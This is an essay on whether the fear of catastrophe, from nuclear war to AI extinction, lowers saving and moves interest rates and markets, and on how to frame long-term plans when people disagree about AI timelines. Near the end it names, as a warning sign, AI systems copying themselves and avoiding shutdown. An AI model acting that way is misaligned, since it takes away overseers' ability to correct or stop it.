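Economists have used the fear of nuclear war to test whether people save less when they expect a catastrophe. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) added a measure of how threatened people felt to a standard equation for the American private saving rate. One measure was the setting of the "doomsday clock" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. In every test, the saving rate was substantially lower when the measured threat was greater.

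He did not regard the tests as conclusive. The clock records the opinion of the magazine's editors, and its hands seldom move, so a few decades of data contain only a handful of changes. Anything else that changed in the same years, such as inflation or taxes, could produce the same pattern. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, also mention a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, which suggested that people saved less where more of them feared a nuclear war. This is weak evidence too, because countries differ in many other ways.

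Answers from individuals are more useful. According to a research grant abstract reposted on Grantome, nobody had yet designed a survey specifically to test the idea, and the project would design one. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after the researchers controlled for many economic, demographic and psychological characteristics. Chow and colleagues give the sample as 431 people, but mistakenly report that fear went with more saving.

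A survey of 431 people would often miss a correlation below about 0.13, so the true link could be weaker than the published one. People's fears and finances were also changing, because Iraq invaded Kuwait between the two rounds and the American economy went into recession. Someone who had just lost her job might have felt gloomy about everything, including the chance of war.

Russett and Slemrod also cite a Gallup poll from the end of 1983, in which 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. If these respondents had thought nobody would survive such a war, a 50% chance would mean a risk of dying in it of nearly 7% a year. At that rate, a dollar in a pension would have an expected value of only 41 cents after 30 years. We would expect half the country to have nearly stopped saving for retirement. Americans saved less than people in most industrialized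 countries, but they did save. Many probably expected some people to survive, or did not mean the number literally.

### People who expect to die young

Many young people already save as if they faced a serious danger. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans aged 28, 38, 48, 58, 68 or 78, who used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how likely they thought they were to live another one, two, five or ten years. The young underestimated their chances of survival, while the old overestimated theirs.

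In an earlier version of the paper, Heimer and colleagues give the example of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4% chance of living another five years but thinks it is 92.8%. He puts his risk of dying in that time at 7.2%, twelve times the actual 0.6%. His estimate amounts to about 1.5% a year, more than the 1% a year implied by a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade.

When Heimer and colleagues put such beliefs into a standard model of saving over a lifetime, the simulated young people saved 26% less than they would with accurate beliefs. The survey gave this result some support, because people with more distorted beliefs about survival were also more likely to save nothing. Heimer and colleagues report that this link was at least as strong as the link between saving and financial literacy.

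Part of the error may come from the slider, since it is hard to express a risk of 0.6% on a scale of 0 to 100. Half of the participants saw official survival statistics, but their beliefs were not much more accurate. Young people who overestimated their risk gave more weight to rare and memorable causes of death, such as plane crashes. Extinction is also rare and easy to dramatize, so campaigners could make some people overestimate its likelihood.

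Better evidence comes from places where life expectancy changed for reasons outside people's control. Chow and colleagues review several such studies. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, researchers corrected the beliefs of people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock. Sri Lanka greatly reduced deaths in childbirth between 1946 and 1953, and each extra year of life expectancy was associated with a 3% increase in years of schooling.

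Among people with the gene for Huntington's disease, those who learned early that they had it were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Yet Oster and colleagues found that at-risk people who had not been tested planned for retirement as if they were healthy. It seems that people change their plans when they know they will die early, but often not when they only suspect it, and a warning of a 10% chance of extinction from AI gives them a suspicion at most.

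### Interest rates as a measure of belief

If many people stopped saving because they expected AI to kill them, interest rates should rise, since borrowers would have to offer more to persuade anyone to lend. Chow and colleagues argue that we can therefore use interest rates to find out what investors believe about AI. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, applies the same reasoning to rapid growth. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years would rather borrow than save, which also raises rates.

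In its simplest form, the argument uses an equation for the real interest rate *r*, meaning the rate after inflation:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1%, growth at 1% and σ equal to 1, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add about one percentage point to ρ, raising the interest rate from 2% to about 3%.

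Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first published the argument in 2023, so they concluded that either powerful AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong about it.

Their evidence about growth is better than their evidence about extinction. Using forecasts from 89 countries, they found that real interest rates tended to rise by 0.2 to 1 percentage point when forecasters expected one percentage point more growth. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most 10% of the variation in changes in rates. For extinction, they had to rely on research about people who expected to die early and on surveys about nuclear war.

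An investor who expects extinction also has little to gain from acting on that belief. If she borrows to pay for a few years of luxury and humanity survives, she has to repay the loan. If she bets that interest rates will rise, she makes money only if other investors come to share her fear while she still has time to spend the winnings. Rates could therefore stay low even if many people privately feared extinction.

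Uncertainty about growth can also push rates down. In a fuller version of the equation, the rate falls by half the variance of consumption growth when σ is 1. If people think AI might either make them rich or put them out of work, the standard deviation of their consumption growth might be 20 percentage points, which would lower the rate by 2 points. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would raise the rate by about as much, offsetting the fall.

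More detailed models disagree about whether expecting transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that richer households will control more of the AI systems that replace workers. This gives people a reason to accumulate wealth before those systems arrive, yet interest rates in the model rise substantially. In a later model by Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If both results are possible, we can't infer what investors think about extinction from whether rates are high or low.

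### What markets did in 2023 to 2026

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) describes a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around major AI model releases. The falls in 2023 and 2024 added up to about 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average yield of about 4.25%. On one reading, investors had lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of either extreme abundance or doom by 3 percentage points. This is surprising because forecasters moved their predictions for artificial general intelligence earlier after the same releases.

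Nearly all the models in that study were closed, meaning their developers kept the parameters secret. Björkegren added models that anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after, yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points for the typical closed model and rose by about as much for the typical open one. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

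It is hard to see why investors would fear extinction more after an open release and less after a closed one, especially as the technology is similar. Some people do think open models are more dangerous, because users can remove the safeguards. But investors may have been thinking about which companies would profit or need to borrow, and companies may have happened to release the two kinds of model at different times. Even if beliefs about the future moved the yields, we couldn't tell from the yields whether investors expected abundance or doom, because either expectation should raise them.

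Share prices also reveal little about how likely investors think extinction is. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models people buying shares in AI companies partly as insurance against an abrupt economic upheaval caused by AI. The risk of extinction makes this insurance less valuable, since nobody would be left to collect. If the upheaval has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, AI shares in the model sell for 10.4 times their yearly dividend when the upheaval carries no risk of extinction and 10.2 times when it carries a 20% risk, a difference too small to detect in real prices.

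None of these market studies measured whether AI has led any household to save less, or anyone to leave university or decide against having children. The Irish Times column is an anecdote, so it can't settle the question either. Researchers would need to ask the same people over several years what they expect from AI and what they have done about it. They would also have to separate fear of extinction from fear of unemployment, which gives people a reason to save more. A student who leaves a computer science course, for example, may expect AI to do the job she was training for rather than to kill her.

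### Early dangers or later ones

Some people who worry about extinction want to concentrate on whatever could happen soonest, because humanity can only deal with a danger in 2046 if it survives until then. Delaying work on later dangers also has advantages, because by 2040 we will know more about them and may have better tools, whereas work on a danger expected in 2030 can't wait.

Others point out that some preparations take a long time. If the sea wall needs 15 years of planning and building, the town has to start by 2031 to be ready for the floods of 2046. Later dangers may also attract less money and fewer people, so an extra researcher could achieve more by working on them. To make up for the chance that nobody will be around in 2046, a dollar spent on that year's floods has to do only 1.2 times as much good as a dollar spent on something immediately useful if the hazard rate is 1% a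 year, but about eight times as much if the rate is 10%.

When both dangers could end humanity, the larger one deserves more effort, whichever comes first, if the aim is to raise the chance of surviving both. Suppose the early danger has a probability *a*, and the later one has a probability *b* if humanity gets that far. The chance of surviving both is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If *a* is 10% and *b* is 50%, taking one percentage point off the early danger raises that chance by 0.5 points, and taking one point off the later danger raises it by 0.9 points. Reducing either danger is worth less when the other is more likely to kill everyone.

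But people who escape the early danger also gain the years before the later one. For someone now aged 60, the 20 years from 2026 to 2046 may be nearly all she has left, so she could reasonably care much more about the early danger. Someone who cares mostly about the very long future should give those years little weight.

People sometimes give an early danger more weight than their own forecasts justify, by planning as if nothing after its most likely date counts. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will make her work pointless by 2030, and a 40% chance that her work will still matter in 2033. One project would produce one result in 2029, and another would produce three in 2033. The slower project has an expected 1.2 useful results (40% of three), and the quicker one can't have more than 1. If she chooses the quicker one because 2033 is "too late", she is ignoring her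 own 40% estimate.

Campaigners disagree about how much attention such dates deserve. Some say that discussing timelines frightens newcomers without telling them what to do, and starts arguments about the forecast instead of the danger. Others reply that good forecasts have made officials take AI seriously, and that a specific forecast can help people who vaguely assume nothing can be done.

### Ways of asking

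The engineer could present her sea wall as a conditional plan, starting with "if we are here in 2045". Neighbours who think extinction is absurd can take the condition for granted, and those who expect extinction can agree that the wall matters only if they are wrong. Card players who are losing use a similar rule. They play as if they could still draw the cards they need, because nothing they do will matter if they don't.

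A conditional plan doesn't settle how much the town should spend. The wall is useful only if people survive, but residents have to pay the taxes now. A neighbour who thinks there is a 12% chance of reaching 2046 could agree with every detail of the plan and still reasonably vote for a much cheaper one. The phrase "if we are here" might also backfire by reminding sceptics of the idea that annoys them. "For the flooding we expect in the 2040s" describes the same plan without mentioning extinction, and is honest unless the person using it thinks the danger is large enough to change the decision.

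The studies of AI warnings by Menon and Zhang, Hoes and Gilardi, and Kestin and Soares did not test conditional plans. Researchers could test one fairly easily by showing residents one of three versions of the same proposal: one that doesn't mention extinction, one that includes the phrase "if we are here in 2045", and one that says AI might kill everyone first. They would need about 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They should ask beforehand how likely people think extinction is, since a version that persuades worried residents may put off the others.

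Another option is to ask for measures that are useful whatever the date. Better ventilation in public buildings would reduce ordinary flu next winter and could save many more lives if someone released an engineered virus in 2040. Supporters don't have to agree on a date, or even on the danger. But a measure that helps a little in every case may not be enough in the worst one. Some measures also depend on dates even though they appear not to. Campaigners for a pause in AI development say it makes sense on any timeline, but a three-year pause means giving up much less than a thirty-year one, and people who see no danger have no reason to want either.

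Advocates of such measures may lose little by leaving out the date, which made little difference to support for automation policies in Menon and Zhang's experiment. It may also help to begin with a benefit people want anyway, since messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction in the campaigners' own test. Neither study shows that people would pay for the measures or keep supporting them.

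The town could also commit for a limited time, by funding the design of the wall until 2031 and then deciding whether to build. This lets residents who disagree about AI support the same first step, and if the worried ones are right, the town will have spent less than the whole wall would have cost. A single vote for five years of funding might also be easier to win than a vote every year, since frightening messages, at least about health, seem to work better when people are asked to do something only once.

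The residents should agree now on what would change their minds in 2031, because they will learn little from having survived five years. They could use the question that sceptics and worried experts settled on in 2023, which was whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They could also add a question about how fast the sea is rising.

The woman with the pension can do the same. She could keep paying in until 2031 and write down today what would persuade her to stop. If she stops paying in for those five years and humanity survives, 30 years from now she will have about $15,000 less for every $1,000 a year she didn't save.
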